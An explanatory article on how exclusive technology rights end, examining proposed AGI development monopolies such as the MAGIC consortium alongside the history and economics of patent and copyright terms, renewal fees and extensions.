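# Expiry dates, renewal votes and condition triggers for exclusive technology rights

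## What an expiring exclusive right is, and why one is proposed for AGI

An exclusive technology right allows one holder to develop or use a technology and legally bars everyone else from doing so. The holder may be a person, a company or a public institution. The grantor, such as a parliament, a regulator or a group of states, gives the right and can renew or end it. Patents are the most familiar kind. Governments have also given companies exclusive rights to trade with a whole region of the world or to broadcast on a particular frequency.

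Grantors usually intend these rights to end. Excluding others from a technology has drawbacks, which the grantor accepts in exchange for something such as an invention or a large investment. Once the exchange is complete, the reason for excluding others is gone.

There are three basic ways to end such a right:

- A fixed term ends on a date set at the start, with no procedure for renewal. When the patent on a new corkscrew runs out, any manufacturer may copy it.
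- A renewable term comes up for a decision at set intervals, and the grantor may extend it each time. A radio station, for example, has to apply again for its licence every few years.
- A condition trigger is a stated event or finding, rather than a date, that ends the right. A town might give one ferry company the sole right to carry passengers across a river until a bridge opens.

Drafters can also combine these, for instance by ending the ferry company's right when the bridge opens or after thirty years, whichever comes first.

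### Five choices in an expiry clause

Two rights of the same length can end very differently, because the length is only part of the clause. Anyone who drafts one has to settle five things:

- What event ends the right? Even a simple event needs a definition. The bridge might "open" when the first pedestrian crosses it, or a year later when it can carry lorries.
- What happens if nobody acts? The right may lapse by itself, or it may carry on until someone stops it.
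- Who decides? It could be the grantor, a court, a committee of experts or, in some designs, the holder.
- By what majority? One official's signature may be enough, or the clause may require a simple majority, two thirds or unanimity.
- What continues after the end? A ferry company that still owns both landing stages may lose its legal monopoly and keep most of its passengers.

The default is the rule for what happens if nobody acts. Under default-expire, the right ends unless the grantor extends it, and under default-continue, the right continues unless the grantor ends it.

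Sunset clauses, which make a law or power lapse on a set date unless lawmakers renew it, are the standard example of default-expire. Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026) describes them as a remedy for laws and agencies that outlive their original purpose. Nolo's legal dictionary entry *Sunset Law* gives the example of a state law that creates a prison drug rehabilitation programme, which shuts down after two years unless the legislature reviews and approves it. Gersen (2007) notes in *Temporary Legislation* that such laws make up a significant portion of the legislative docket in the United States.

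Unlike an expiring right, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships, stayed in force after its minimum term unless a signatory gave notice to end it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recounts that after about fourteen years any signatory could end the treaty by giving two years' notice.

The difference between default-expire and default-continue matters most when the grantor is divided or busy with something else. Deadlock ends a right under default-expire and preserves it under default-continue, so the default also determines which side has to assemble a majority. Under default-continue, a scheduled review can produce a report and still leave the holder's right unchanged, so a review date is not an expiry date, though the two are easy to confuse.

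### The MAGIC proposal

Some researchers want to grant an exclusive right over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful cognitive work. Definitions of AGI vary, which is a practical problem for any right meant to expire "when AGI arrives".

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) give the clearest version of the idea in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. They propose an international body, set up by treaty, that would be the only institution in the world permitted to develop advanced AI. Its researchers would work in a single, highly secure facility or, as a fallback, in a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories.

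A moratorium would ban everyone else from training any AI model with more than a set amount of computing power, initially 10^24 floating-point operations (the elementary arithmetic steps researchers use to measure the size of a training run). Member states would order cloud-computing companies to block larger runs and check one another's enforcement. Over the longer term, they would also have to track advanced chips and restrict exports to countries that stayed out. AI for narrow purposes, such as medical imaging or fraud detection, would continue as before. Members would share the benefits, first scientific results and later also income from more general systems.

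The reasons for the proposal are about safety. Hausenloy and colleagues argue that tests on a finished model come too late, because a system's abilities may grow rapidly during training. They add that nobody understands the internal computations of current models, and that some of these models' abilities were discovered only after millions of people had begun using them. Competition also discourages safer designs, which are likely to be less capable, at least at first, so a company that adopts them falls behind one that does not. A developer without rivals could start with models no more capable than existing ones, prove them safe, and only then expand slowly.

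Competition between developers is the most direct reason for an exclusive right. Governments could in principle deal with late testing and poor understanding by requiring approval before each large training run, while still allowing several developers. They would find it harder to remove the pressure these developers put on one another.

*Taking control* (Miotti, 2023), a set of recommendations for that year's AI safety summit in Britain, argues that advanced AI could cause human extinction. It argues that developers should therefore have to produce evidence that their systems are safe before building them, rather than wait for auditors to find evidence of danger.

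The MAGIC paper also concedes that concentrating research in one place could be inefficient, and that a variety of groups would probably make faster progress on safety. It leaves political feasibility aside.

### What the proposal provides for its own end

The MAGIC paper proposes no expiry date or renewal vote for the monopoly. It specifies no event that would end it and no procedure for dissolving the consortium.

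Neither the changing computing threshold nor the provision for pausing work would limit MAGIC's exclusive right. The threshold would fall over time, because better algorithms make it possible to build a powerful system with less computation, and each reduction would close more of the field to outsiders. MAGIC would stop building if it could not prove its models safe, and would wait for new evidence before starting again, but the ban on everyone else would stay in force during the pause.

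This seems to result more from how supporters saw the proposal than from an oversight. *Taking control* includes model wording for governments that describes the consortium as "a long-term solution to reach a stable, global equilibrium on AI".

A companion text, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), comes closer to an end condition. Miotti drafts the moratorium as a treaty run by an international agency that the parties would negotiate later. (In *Taking control*, MAGIC sets the thresholds.) Under Article VI, the moratorium threshold "may be lifted" if the agency acquires "compelling evidence" that it can safely build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human performance in most or all domains.

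This leaves much about the five choices open. The event is a finding about safety, but the draft sets no test for what counts as compelling. If nobody acts, the moratorium continues, and even a positive finding only permits the agency to lift it. The agency makes the finding, by a majority that the draft does not specify. On what happens afterward, the parties promise only to work in good faith on distributing the benefits of safe AI.

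The evidence would also be about the agency's own ability to build safely. An agency could show that it can build safely and still believe, perhaps correctly, that no one else can, and the finding would then support keeping the monopoly.

Miotti's draft treaty provides for a conference of the parties at least once a year, but the conference reviews a treaty that continues by default. A state can withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests, but the treaty remains in force for the others.

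More recently, Miotti has emphasized prohibition. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urges governments to act without waiting for another warning shot. A ban that applied to everyone would leave no one holding an exclusive right, so it would avoid the difficulty of taking that right away.

### The problem with a temporary monopoly

Other supporters of a single developer defend it as a temporary, or at least possibly temporary, arrangement. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) calls for "at least a short-term monopoly" held by a coalition of countries led by the United States. The monopoly is meant to let the developer slow down if AI begins to improve very quickly, since it would have no close rival. The note suggests that even a pause of a few months could be hugely valuable. The draft treaty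 in its appendix describes itself as an interim arrangement. The note also lists the concentration and abuse of power among the disadvantages of such a project, compared with regulated private companies.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a public-private partnership of the United States and its allies. It similarly admits that power over advanced AI is already heavily concentrated and that its plan could reduce the number of leading projects from perhaps four to perhaps one.

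Delaying superintelligence does not require a monopoly. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposes that the world postpone superintelligence until 2040 while dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. *A Narrow Path* recommends measures meant to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for twenty years. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would postpone superintelligence until adequate safeguards exist, potentially for decades.

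But a general ban can turn into an exclusive right. Finke reports that one of this last proposal's conditions for ending its restrictions is the creation of a globally monitored AI project. Finke assumes that the original limits would continue to bind everyone outside that project. If so, the project would have a monopoly once the general ban ended, and someone would still have to write a clause to end that monopoly.

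Finke observes that how to weaken or end an AI agreement has received little attention, because early proposals concentrated on the restrictions. Existing treaties are only a partial guide. Finke surveyed a group of arms-control and environmental agreements and found none with specific criteria for declaring the whole treaty void. Some had fixed terms, such as the fifteen-year term of the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, but their exit provisions mostly deal with a single state that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its goal.

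An expiry clause would be harder to carry out for an AGI monopoly, because the holder would have spent years growing stronger. MAGIC, for example, would employ many of the world's leading AI researchers. Their work would be secret, with prison as a possible penalty for disclosure, and non-compete clauses would keep them from similar projects after they left. These measures have sound security reasons, but when member states had to decide whether to end the monopoly, they would depend on the holder for most of what they knew about the risks, and few people outside it would have recent experience with the most advanced systems. Governments that received a share of the income would also have a financial reason to extend the arrangement. Finke warns that a successful global project could become powerful compared with a single signatory state.

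The clause can also fail by ending the monopoly on schedule while advanced AI is still dangerous, which restarts the race the monopoly was supposed to stop. For the proposal's supporters, a clause that is very easy to trigger may therefore be as bad as one that never takes effect.

### Why older exclusive rights are informative

No one has ever held an exclusive right to develop AGI, so evidence about how one might end has to come from elsewhere. The precedents in the MAGIC paper include the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. These show that states can restrict a technology or keep it secret, but they offer little evidence about how a sole developer gives up its position.

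Patents, company charters, licences and sunset clauses provide a longer record of what happens as an end date approaches, but each differs from an AGI monopoly in important ways.

Patents show how holders of an exclusive right behave when each extra year is worth money to them. But a patent covers one invention, and the inventor has to publish it, so competitors can study the design and look for a way around it. MAGIC would close off a whole field and keep its most sensitive results confidential.

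Company charters are closer to an AGI monopoly in some respects. A state gave one organization a sole right, came to rely on that organization, and then had to negotiate with it over renewal. But a single government could change the law on its own, whereas the states granting an AGI monopoly would have to agree with one another.

Broadcast and utility licences come up for renewal repeatedly, so we can see how regulators treat the current holder when someone else wants the licence. But the stakes are much lower than with AGI, and a competent rival is often ready to take over, while there might not be one after a long AGI moratorium.

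Sunset clauses provide the largest body of evidence on default expiry, but most of them apply to public programmes or government powers, which have no exclusive holder. A mistaken lapse is also easier to reverse for an ordinary law than for an AGI monopoly. A legislature can pass the law again the following year, but states might be unable to restore the monopoly once other developers had trained comparable systems.

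## How long a patent should last

A patent has a fixed term, so it ends without a vote, whether or not the holder has recovered the cost of developing the invention.

Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research*, note that makers of generic drugs are usually ready to enter the market as soon as a patent expires, and that expiry tends to change the branded drug's profitability sharply. Generic firms can prepare because the inventor has published the invention and the expiry date is known in advance.

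The difficulty with a fixed term is therefore choosing its length. The grantor has to choose before anyone knows what the invention will earn, and no later review corrects a mistake.

### From 14 years to 20

The English Parliament wrote the best-known early patent term into the Statute of Monopolies in 1624. The Statute made monopolies unlawful in general, with an exception for inventions. A commentary in the archive Primary Sources on Copyright describes it as largely a restatement of what the common-law courts had decided over the previous two decades. Section VI allowed the Crown to give the "true and first Inventor" of a new manufacture a patent for up to fourteen years, provided that others were not already using the invention and the patent did not harm the state, for example by raising prices at home. The fourteen years ran from the first grant, so on this wording a holder could not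 extend the term by obtaining a second grant for the same invention.

Fourteen years was a maximum, whereas the modern international rule sets a minimum. TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's 1994 agreement on intellectual property, requires members to protect patents for at least twenty years from the filing date, according to a guide by UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body. The United States used this rule to challenge Canada, which had kept a different and sometimes shorter term for applications filed before October 1989, and a WTO (2000) panel ruled in favor of the United States.

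The United States used to protect patents for seventeen years from the date of grant, then switched to twenty years from the first filing. *Optimal Patent Policy for Pharmaceutical Industry* (Izhak, Saxell and Takalo, 2020) uses this change as a natural experiment. If an application spent three years at the patent office, the patent lasted seventeen years under either rule, but if it spent five years there, the new rule shortened protection by two years.

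### Nordhaus's trade-off

Neither the fourteen-year nor the twenty-year patent term came from a calculation. The economist William Nordhaus supplied the standard method for calculating a patent's best length in the late 1960s. His *The Optimal Life of a Patent* starts from the fact that information is expensive to produce but cheap to reproduce. Without protection, firms may not do the research, or may keep the results to themselves.

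The full model appeared in a 1969 book and concerns a firm whose research lowers its own production costs. As Scherer (2015) explains in *First Mover Advantages and Optimal Patent Protection*, more research brings a larger cost reduction, and a longer patent makes more research worth paying for. For an ordinary improvement, though, the patent holder leaves the price unchanged and keeps the saving. Buyers gain only when the patent expires and competition pushes the price down to the new cost. Each added year of protection thus encourages research but delays the benefit to buyers.

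Budish, Roin and Williams (2016), in *Patents and Research Investments*, restate the trade-off for new products. If an invention stays useful for longer than its patent lasts, a firm goes ahead with the research when

p × T × π ≥ c

where p is the probability of success, T the patent term in years, π the yearly profit under monopoly and c the cost of the research. (To keep the algebra short, they assume that profits grow at the discount rate, so a year of profit counts the same whenever it comes.)

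Suppose that two projects each have an even chance of success and, if successful, would each earn $10 million a year under patent. The first costs $100 million, so the firm needs a twenty-year patent to break even. The second costs $30 million and needs only six years. A twenty-year term is long enough to justify both projects, but buyers of the second invention pay monopoly prices for fourteen years longer than necessary.

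An extra year of patent life therefore has a benefit and a cost:

- The benefit is the number of additional inventions that the extra year makes worthwhile, multiplied by their average net value to society.
- The cost is one more year of deadweight loss on every invention that firms would have made anyway and that people still use. Deadweight loss is the value of sales that never happen because the monopoly price is too high for some buyers. The high price that other buyers pay is a transfer to the holder and does not count.

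At the best patent term, the benefit of another year equals its cost. The term should be longer in fields where research responds strongly to patents, and shorter in fields where most inventions would appear without them. Budish and colleagues suggest, as an example, that software inventions are more likely than medical ones to appear without patents. If so, software patents should expire sooner.

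All of this sets the term by the reward an inventor needs, which is not the reason for granting a monopoly on safety grounds.

### What an added year is worth

Holders care more about early profits than late ones. If an invention earns π a year and the holder discounts the future at a rate r, a patent of T years is worth

∫₀ᵀ π e^(−rt) dt = (π/r)(1 − e^(−rT))

A patent that never expired would be worth π/r, where π is the yearly profit and r is the discount rate. A patent that lasts T years is worth a fraction 1 − e^(−rT) of that. The table shows this fraction at discount rates of 5% and 12%. Scherer uses the 12% rate in simulations of company research.

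| Patent term | Share at 5% | Share at 12% |
|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 50% | 81% |
| 20 years | 63% | 91% |
| 40 years | 86% | 99% |

Suppose a patent earns the same profit every year. If the company discounts future profits at 5% a year, doubling the term from twenty years to forty adds 23 percentage points of the value of a permanent patent. At 12%, it adds about 8 points, and even a permanent patent would be worth only about a tenth more than a twenty-year one.

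The formula alone does not show that long terms are wasteful. The public's losses in those late years are also far away, and if the public discounts them at the same rate as the patent holder does, the present value of the loss from an added year shrinks in proportion to the incentive.

The case for a limited term rests partly on diminishing returns. Once firms have taken up the best projects, an extra year of protection adds fewer or poorer inventions, but it extends monopoly pricing on all the existing ones. The case is also stronger if companies are less patient than the public. A company that discounts at 12% values a dollar of profit twenty years away at 9 cents, while a public that discounts at 5% values a dollar of loss in the same year at 37 cents.

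### Long and narrow, or short and broad

Lawmakers can also change an inventor's reward by adjusting the patent's breadth, which is how different a rival product must be to avoid infringing it. A narrow patent on a corkscrew might cover one arrangement of levers, while a broad one might cover every corkscrew that works by leverage.

Gilbert and Shapiro (1990), in *Optimal Patent Length and Breadth*, give conditions under which a patent should last forever and be just broad enough to pay for the invention. Pollock (2006), in a summary of the literature, notes that they model breadth as the price the patent holder may charge. The intuition is that a high price does disproportionate damage, so it is better to pay the inventor a little for a long time.

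If a product costs nothing to make and sells 100 − P units a year at a price of P, an unrestricted monopolist charges 50, earns 2,500 a year and causes an annual deadweight loss of 1,250. If a narrow patent holds the price to about 15, the holder earns roughly half as much, but the loss falls to about 110. At a 5% discount rate, a perpetual patent this narrow is worth the same to the holder as fourteen years of full monopoly and causes less than a fifth of the total loss.

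In Paul Klemperer's 1990 model, the best length for a patent depends on how buyers respond to a higher price. Some switch to an unpatented substitut that suits them less well, while others stop buying that type of product altogether. If all buyers find substitutes equally inconvenient, the holder of a narrow patent will set a price just low enough to keep them, so a long, narrow patent does little harm. But if all buyers value the product equally, the holder of even a very broad patent can charge exactly what the product is worth to them without losing any of them. The patent should then be broad, and it can be short because the holder earns so much while it lasts.

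The models so far leave out rivals who spend money to get around the patent. Gallini (1992), in *Patent Policy and Costly Imitation*, includes them and concludes that patents should be short. The longer a patent lasts, the more a rival gains by inventing around it instead of waiting for it to expire. Extra years may therefore bring the inventor more competition and no more profit, while rivals spend research money duplicating an existing invention. Gallini recommends a term short enough to make inventing around the patent unattractive. Broad protection also discourages it.

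A longer patent term increases both the holder's reward and a rival's incentive to defeat the patent. In the model of Izhak and colleagues, a rival who defeats the patent now instead of waiting T years for it to expire gains the share 1 − e^(−rT) of a perpetual stream of its own profits. The holder's reward follows the same formula.

Denicolò (1996) connects much of the disagreement to the kind of competition a patent limits. Roughly, the less efficient that competition would be, the stronger the case for broad, short patents.

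American drug patents allow a test of Gallini's mechanism. Since 1984, generic manufacturers have been able to seek approval before a patent expires by certifying that the patent is invalid or that their product does not infringe it. Izhak and colleagues compared patents that took at least three years to examine with patents examined faster, before and after two changes in the law. The switch to a term of twenty years from filing cut the effective term of the slower patents by 17% relative to the others, and the rate of successful early challenges fell by 8 to 10 percentage points. A 1999 law that compensated holders for delays at the patent office lengthened the slower patents by 10%, and the rate rose by 7 percentage points.

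The effect appears in both directions, so it is less likely to be a coincidence. Izhak and colleagues conclude that drug patents should probably be shorter and broader. Their evidence on length is better than their evidence on breadth, which relies partly on differences between strict and lenient examiners, whom the patent office does not assign entirely at random. They also infer the effect on innovation from how generic firms behave rather than measuring research, and they leave out how patents affect later inventions that build on earlier ones.

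### Renewal fees

If different inventions need different terms, the patent office could set a term for each. Arditti (1966), in *A Word on Optimal Patent Life*, proposed a variable patent life, just long enough to persuade the inventor to begin the research. To set it, the office would need to know the expected costs and profits of each project. Inventors know these better than the office does, and they would have an incentive to exaggerate the costs.

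Renewal fees avoid part of this problem. In most countries, a patent lapses if its holder stops paying them. The United States Patent and Trademark Office, for example, collects fees three and a half, seven and a half and eleven and a half years after the grant. A holder who expects to earn $1,000 from the remaining years of a patent will not pay $4,000 to keep it. The invention then becomes free for everyone to use, without any official having to work out its value.

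Economists can also learn about the value of patents from renewal decisions. Ariel Pakes showed in 1986 that a holder may sensibly pay to keep a patent that earns nothing yet, because it might become valuable later. *Patent Protection*, an analysis of West German patents from 1953 to 1988 in computers, textiles, combustion engines and pharmaceuticals, found that holders finish learning about an invention's prospects within six years and that inventions become obsolete quickly. Budish and colleagues cite a 1986 study by Mark Schankerman and Pakes for the similar conclusion that many inventions are obsolete long before their patents expire. Medicines are an exception, since many still bring in large revenues near the end of the term.

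Francesca Cornelli and Mark Schankerman argued in 1999 that a uniform patent term gives less productive researchers too much incentive and more productive ones too little. If a patent office instead charges higher fees for longer protection, only firms with valuable inventions will pay for the additional years.

A renewal fee is an unusual default-expire rule because the holder makes the decision and can only end the right early. It works well for rights of low value. But the owner of a very profitable drug will pay any ordinary fee, so the patents that cost the public most last until the maximum term runs out.

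### Why cancer drugs for late-stage patients get more trials

A twenty-year patent rarely gives twenty years of exclusive sales. Drug companies almost always patent a compound before testing it in patients, so part of the term passes during the tests. If a drug reaches the market L years after filing, the patent provides a fraction 1 − e^(−r(20−L)) of the value of a perpetual monopoly, counted from launch, where r is the discount rate. At a 5% rate, this is 63% for a drug that goes on sale immediately, 39% for one that takes ten years and under 10% for one that takes eighteen.

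Companies are therefore likely to prefer products that they can bring to market quickly, even when slower ones would do more good. Budish and colleagues looked for this bias in cancer research, where the length of a trial depends heavily on how long patients live. Regulators usually want evidence that a drug extends survival, which takes less time to gather when the patients are very ill. Of two prostate cancer trials published in 2011, a company funded the one for patients whose cancer had spread, which took three years, while the US National Cancer Institute funded the one for patients at an early stage, which took eighteen.

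A study matched a registry of cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 with survival records for 201 combinations of cancer type and stage. Metastatic cancers, which have spread to distant parts of the body, had a five-year survival rate of about 10% and nearly 12,000 trials. Localized cancers had a survival rate of about 70% and just over 6,000 trials. Only about 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer. Across the 201 groups, a survival rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8.7% fewer trials, and adjusting for the number of patients made little difference to this result.

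This pattern might also arise because early-stage cancers are scientifically harder to treat or because their patients want new drugs less. To check, Budish and colleagues looked at leukaemias and lymphomas, for which regulators accept blood counts and similar measurements as substitutes for survival. These surrogate endpoints allow short trials even when patients live a long time. Blood cancers had about 112% more trials than other cancers with similar survival rates, and their trial numbers did not decline as survival rates rose. Among cancers that kill quickly, where surrogates save little time, blood cancers did not have significantly more trials than others. This makes it less likely that blood cancers are simply easier to study.

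However, shorter trials appeal to everyone, so a preference for them does not prove that companies choose badly. Comparing publicly and privately funded trials addresses this. For each 10-point rise in survival, the number of publicly funded trials fell by 8.6%, and the number of privately funded trials fell by a further 4.4%. Of the roughly 120 trials with a known sponsor that lasted more than twenty years, essentially all had public funding. Sponsor data were missing for about half of the full sample, but that would distort the comparison only if the gaps were related to survival.

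Budish and colleagues estimate that American patients diagnosed in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life, valued at $89 billion, because of long delays before sale. They do not attribute all of this loss to patents, and patent reform would address only the part that patents cause. Companies may also undervalue distant profits because, for example, their managers care too much about short-term results. The researchers cannot separate this from the effect of a fixed patent term with their data.

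### Whether a longer term brings more research

To use Nordhaus's model, a government needs to know how much more research an extra year of protection would produce. Almost half a century after the model appeared, Budish and colleagues concluded in a 2016 review that there was essentially no credible evidence on this.

Japan strengthened its patents in 1988, and researchers found no resulting increase in research by Japanese firms. A study of drug patent laws in 26 countries and another of major reforms in 60 countries over 150 years found similar results for domestic research. But most of these countries are small parts of a world market, and a Swiss drug company will not change its plans much when one modest export market lengthens its patents. These studies also provide little evidence about what would happen if the United States changed its term.

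David Abrams's study of the American switch to a term of twenty years from filing found a response equivalent to 66% more patent applications for each added year. Abrams acknowledged that applicants may simply have moved their filings to benefit from the new rules. A longer term also makes it more attractive to patent existing work, so applications can rise without any new research.

Another estimate, from the cancer data, is that each additional year raises research investment by 7% to 24%, if shorter trials encourage research only by lengthening the useful part of the patent. Budish and colleagues call this assumption very strong. At a 5% discount rate, an eleventh year of protected sales raises the value of a ten-year right by about 7.5%. At the top of the range, research would therefore grow about three times as fast as the reward. That seems high, and it may partly reflect the other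 advantages of finishing a trial sooner.

Surveys of companies suggest that patents have a limited effect on research in most industries. In a survey cited by Scherer, 25 British firms estimated that having to license all their patents at reasonable royalties would reduce their research spending by 8% on average. In Edwin Mansfield's 1986 survey, 100 American companies reported that about 14% of their inventions would not have been developed without patents. If abolishing patents would have a limited effect on average, changing the term by a year or two would presumably have a much smaller one.

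Being first gives a firm other advantages, which may last after its patent ends. Scherer's list includes secrecy, a brand that customers trust and lower costs from production experience. A company developing a rival to a new airliner may need as much time and money as the original manufacturer did. A generic drug company needs far less to copy a drug, which helps explain why patents matter so much more in medicine.

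### What a uniform term gets wrong

A single patent term is too long for some inventions and too short for others. The present system gives the least protection after launch to the products that take longest to develop, whereas the best policy in the 2015 model gives them the most. A company will take on a slow project only if the product would be especially valuable, so the projects that an extra year of protection would make worthwhile are unusually good, and the cost of the added monopoly comes later. This result depends on simplified assumptions about the range of possible inventions, including that inventions of every speed respond equally to a longer term.

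A more modest reform would start the patent term when the product goes on sale. Every drug would then get the same number of years of protection on the market, however long its trials took. American law already does something similar for biologic drugs, which are made from living cells or organisms. Since 2010 they have had twelve years of exclusivity from the date of approval, alongside any patents. The law also extends patents to make up for some of the time lost in trials.

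A later starting point must be tied to a clear event. For a medicine, regulatory approval is public and hard to fake, although the company still influences when it applies. Software has no equivalent event. A firm could release a limited test version, sell it to a few customers for years and argue that the real launch had not yet happened.

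## How holders of patents and copyrights obtained longer terms

A legislature that sets a fixed term can also change it. Some holders have asked lawmakers for an exception for a single invention, and others have persuaded them to lengthen every term at once. Others have acquired new rights around a product whose original patent was about to expire.

### Watt's steam engine

James Watt obtained a patent on a more efficient steam engine in January 1769. It was due to expire in 1783, after the usual fourteen years, but in February 1775 Watt asked Parliament for more time. According to *The Myth of Mr Burke and Mr Watt* (Johnson, 2016), he claimed that the invention had not yet paid adequately and that improving the engine would take more money. Within three months, Parliament passed the Fire Engine Act, which extended the patent to 1800 and more than doubled its original term.

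The Statute of Monopolies limited what the Crown could grant, but a later Parliament could still make exceptions. These were rare, and Parliament had passed none in the previous twenty-five years.

Johnson finds no evidence that the politician Edmund Burke spoke on the bill, and the House of Commons recorded no count of votes, although many historians repeat a story that Burke spoke eloquently against the monopoly and lost the vote. Burke did oppose the bill, probably on behalf of constituents in Bristol with an interest in mines, and amendments removed most of the objections. In the same session he supported extending a porcelain patent that belonged to a political ally. General Conway, who seems to have led the opposition to Watt, obtained an extension of a kiln patent twenty years later.

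Hardly anyone involved seems to have objected to extensions as such. The Commons rejected an amendment for a kind of compulsory licence, which would have let others use Watt's engine on set terms. Watt told his father that the bill would have failed without "many friends of great interest".

### Extensions for inventors who had earned too little

Britain moved decisions on extending patents out of Parliament in 1835. Hansard records that during the debate, a speaker in the House of Lords complained that an applicant might pay for lawyers and witnesses for sixty days, only for twelve lords who had heard none of the evidence to come in and vote. Under the new law, the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council, which acted as a court, heard each case and could advise the Crown to grant up to seven more years. The *Judicial Committee Act 1844* raised the maximum to fourteen years for inventors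 who could not recover their expense and labour in seven.

In 1897, for example, the committee extended a patent on electrical railway signals. Scientific American's *Extensions of Patents* reported the next year that the inventor had made no profit because railway companies disliked untried methods.

In 1918 the High Court of Australia cited a judge's description of a patent as something like a contract, in which the public accepts a temporary monopoly in return for free use of the invention afterward. An extension, even for a good reason, delays the free use the public was promised.

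The United States introduced a similar procedure in 1836. Inventors could get seven years added to the original fourteen by showing that they had failed, "without neglect or fault", to earn a reasonable reward. At first a board of three officials decided whether to grant the extension, but in 1848 Congress gave that power to the Commissioner of Patents alone.

Few inventors applied in the early years. The US Patent Office's *Annual Report of the Commissioner of Patents for 1848* lists nine applications, of which two succeeded. Twenty years later both the number of applications and the success rate were much higher, as the Office's annual reports for 1869, 1870, 1871 and 1872 show:

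| Year | Applications to extend | Patents extended | Extended as share of applications | Patents that expired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1869 | 153 | 108 | 71% | 2,083 |
| 1870 | 200 | 111 | 56% | 2,543 |
| 1871 | 204 | 158 | 77% | 2,654 |
| 1872 | 285 | 240 | 84% | 2,481 |
| Total | 842 | 617 | 73% | 9,761 |

The percentages are approximate because the Office sometimes decided a case the year after it received the application. In 1861, for example, it extended 21 patents but received only 16 applications. Still, most holders who applied for more time in these years clearly got it. The Office extended only about six patents for every hundred that expired, so most holders clearly did not apply, presumably because most old patents were not worth the trouble.

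The procedure may have favored applicants. The acting commissioner complained in the 1870 report that applicants tended to file at the last moment, which left little time for a careful hearing before the patent expired. Notices of applications were scattered across several newspapers, so a manufacturer who wanted to object could easily miss one. The inventor also knew far more than the Office about what the invention had earned.

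### Why the United States abolished extensions

In March 1861 Congress replaced the fourteen-year term, which could be extended to twenty-one, with a uniform term of seventeen years and prohibited extensions of new patents. The extensions in the table were for patents granted before the change. Scientific American explained in 1887 that the three added years were supposed to be equivalent to an extension for everybody.

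Lobbying had also hurt the reputation of patent extensions. Inventors could still ask Congress for a special act, even after the Patent Office had granted an extension. In 1858 the Senate considered a bill for the family of an inventor named Crompton, who had become insane. Scientific American's *Extension of a Patent* reports that Senator Clingman of North Carolina said he had never seen such a bill that deserved to pass. That January the magazine had promised in *Patent Extensions and Lobbyists in Congress* to keep watch on the "Congress vampires" and their lobbyists. It argued in *Why we Oppose the Extension of Patents* that private bills exposed legislators to corruption and were unnecessary while the Patent Office had a general procedure.

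The 1861 law, however, abolished the general procedure. Mortimer Leggett, the Commissioner of Patents, called this a mistake in his 1872 annual report. He argued that many inventors were poor and had to sell their patents cheaply before the public understood what the inventions were worth, and that only the extension gave them a second chance. The law did support this purpose. In *Wilson v. Rousseau* (1846), the Supreme Court held that an extension belonged to the inventor or the inventor's estate, not to whoever had bought the original term, although buyers who already used the patented machine could keep using it. A longer uniform term does less for such an inventor, because the buyer usually gets the extra years as well. Leggett said little about the customers who paid for these extensions.

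After 1861, holders of the new seventeen-year patents had to persuade Congress to extend them, and almost none succeeded. Scientific American wrote in 1887 of hundreds of applications, but Hopkins and Bond, in *History Of The American Patent System Part 2*, could not find any seventeen-year patent that Congress had extended. Inventors presumably felt underpaid as often as before, but each extension now required a busy Congress to pass a law, whereas previously one official could sign a certificate.

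### The 1998 copyright extension

Copyright holders have been more successful with general laws. An American copyright originally lasted fourteen years and could be renewed once. By 1909 the maximum was fifty-six years. Starting in 1962, Congress passed nine temporary extensions so that old copyrights would not expire while it worked on a law with a longer term. That law, passed in 1976, gave existing works a total of seventy-five years.

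The Copyright Term Extension Act of 1998 added twenty years to US copyright terms. For new works by individual authors, the term went from fifty years after the author's death to seventy. The extension also covered existing works. Disney was among the companies that lobbied for the law. The copyright on *Steamboat Willie*, its first released Mickey Mouse film, dated from 1928. It would have expired in 1984 under the 1909 law and in 2003 under the 1976 law, but the 1998 act extended it to the end of 2023.

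Eric Eldred, who published out-of-copyright books online, challenged the law. The US Constitution allows Congress to grant copyrights only for "limited Times", and Eldred argued that Congress could evade this limit by extending the term again whenever it was about to run out.

Seventeen economists, including five Nobel laureates, submitted a brief in *Eldred v. Ashcroft* on what the extra years were worth. They considered an author who lives for thirty years after writing a book. The old law protected the book for eighty years and the new one for a hundred. With equal royalties every year and an interest rate of 7%, the increase in the present value of the royalties is

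(1 − 1.07⁻¹⁰⁰) / (1 − 1.07⁻⁸⁰) − 1 ≈ 0.33%

An author who expected $10,000 from a book under the old law could expect about $33 more under the longer term. The increase depends on the interest rate, and would be 4.6% at a rate of 3%. These figures assume equal royalties for a century, which is generous because most books stop selling within a few years. The longer term added no incentive to write books that already existed.

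The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis later objected that a small increase in reward could still matter if many works were almost worth producing. They also thought an owner might take better care of an old work than the public would. Neither point makes the incentive larger, and the second would justify extending copyright forever.

In January 2003 the Supreme Court upheld the law by seven votes to two. The majority reasoned that a term of ninety-five years is still limited, that earlier Congresses had also extended existing copyrights, and that it was up to Congress to judge whether the policy was wise. Europe already protected works for seventy years after the author's death, and the Court accepted matching that term as a reasonable aim. In dissent, Justice Breyer calculated that the new term gave authors more than 99% of the value of a perpetual copyright.

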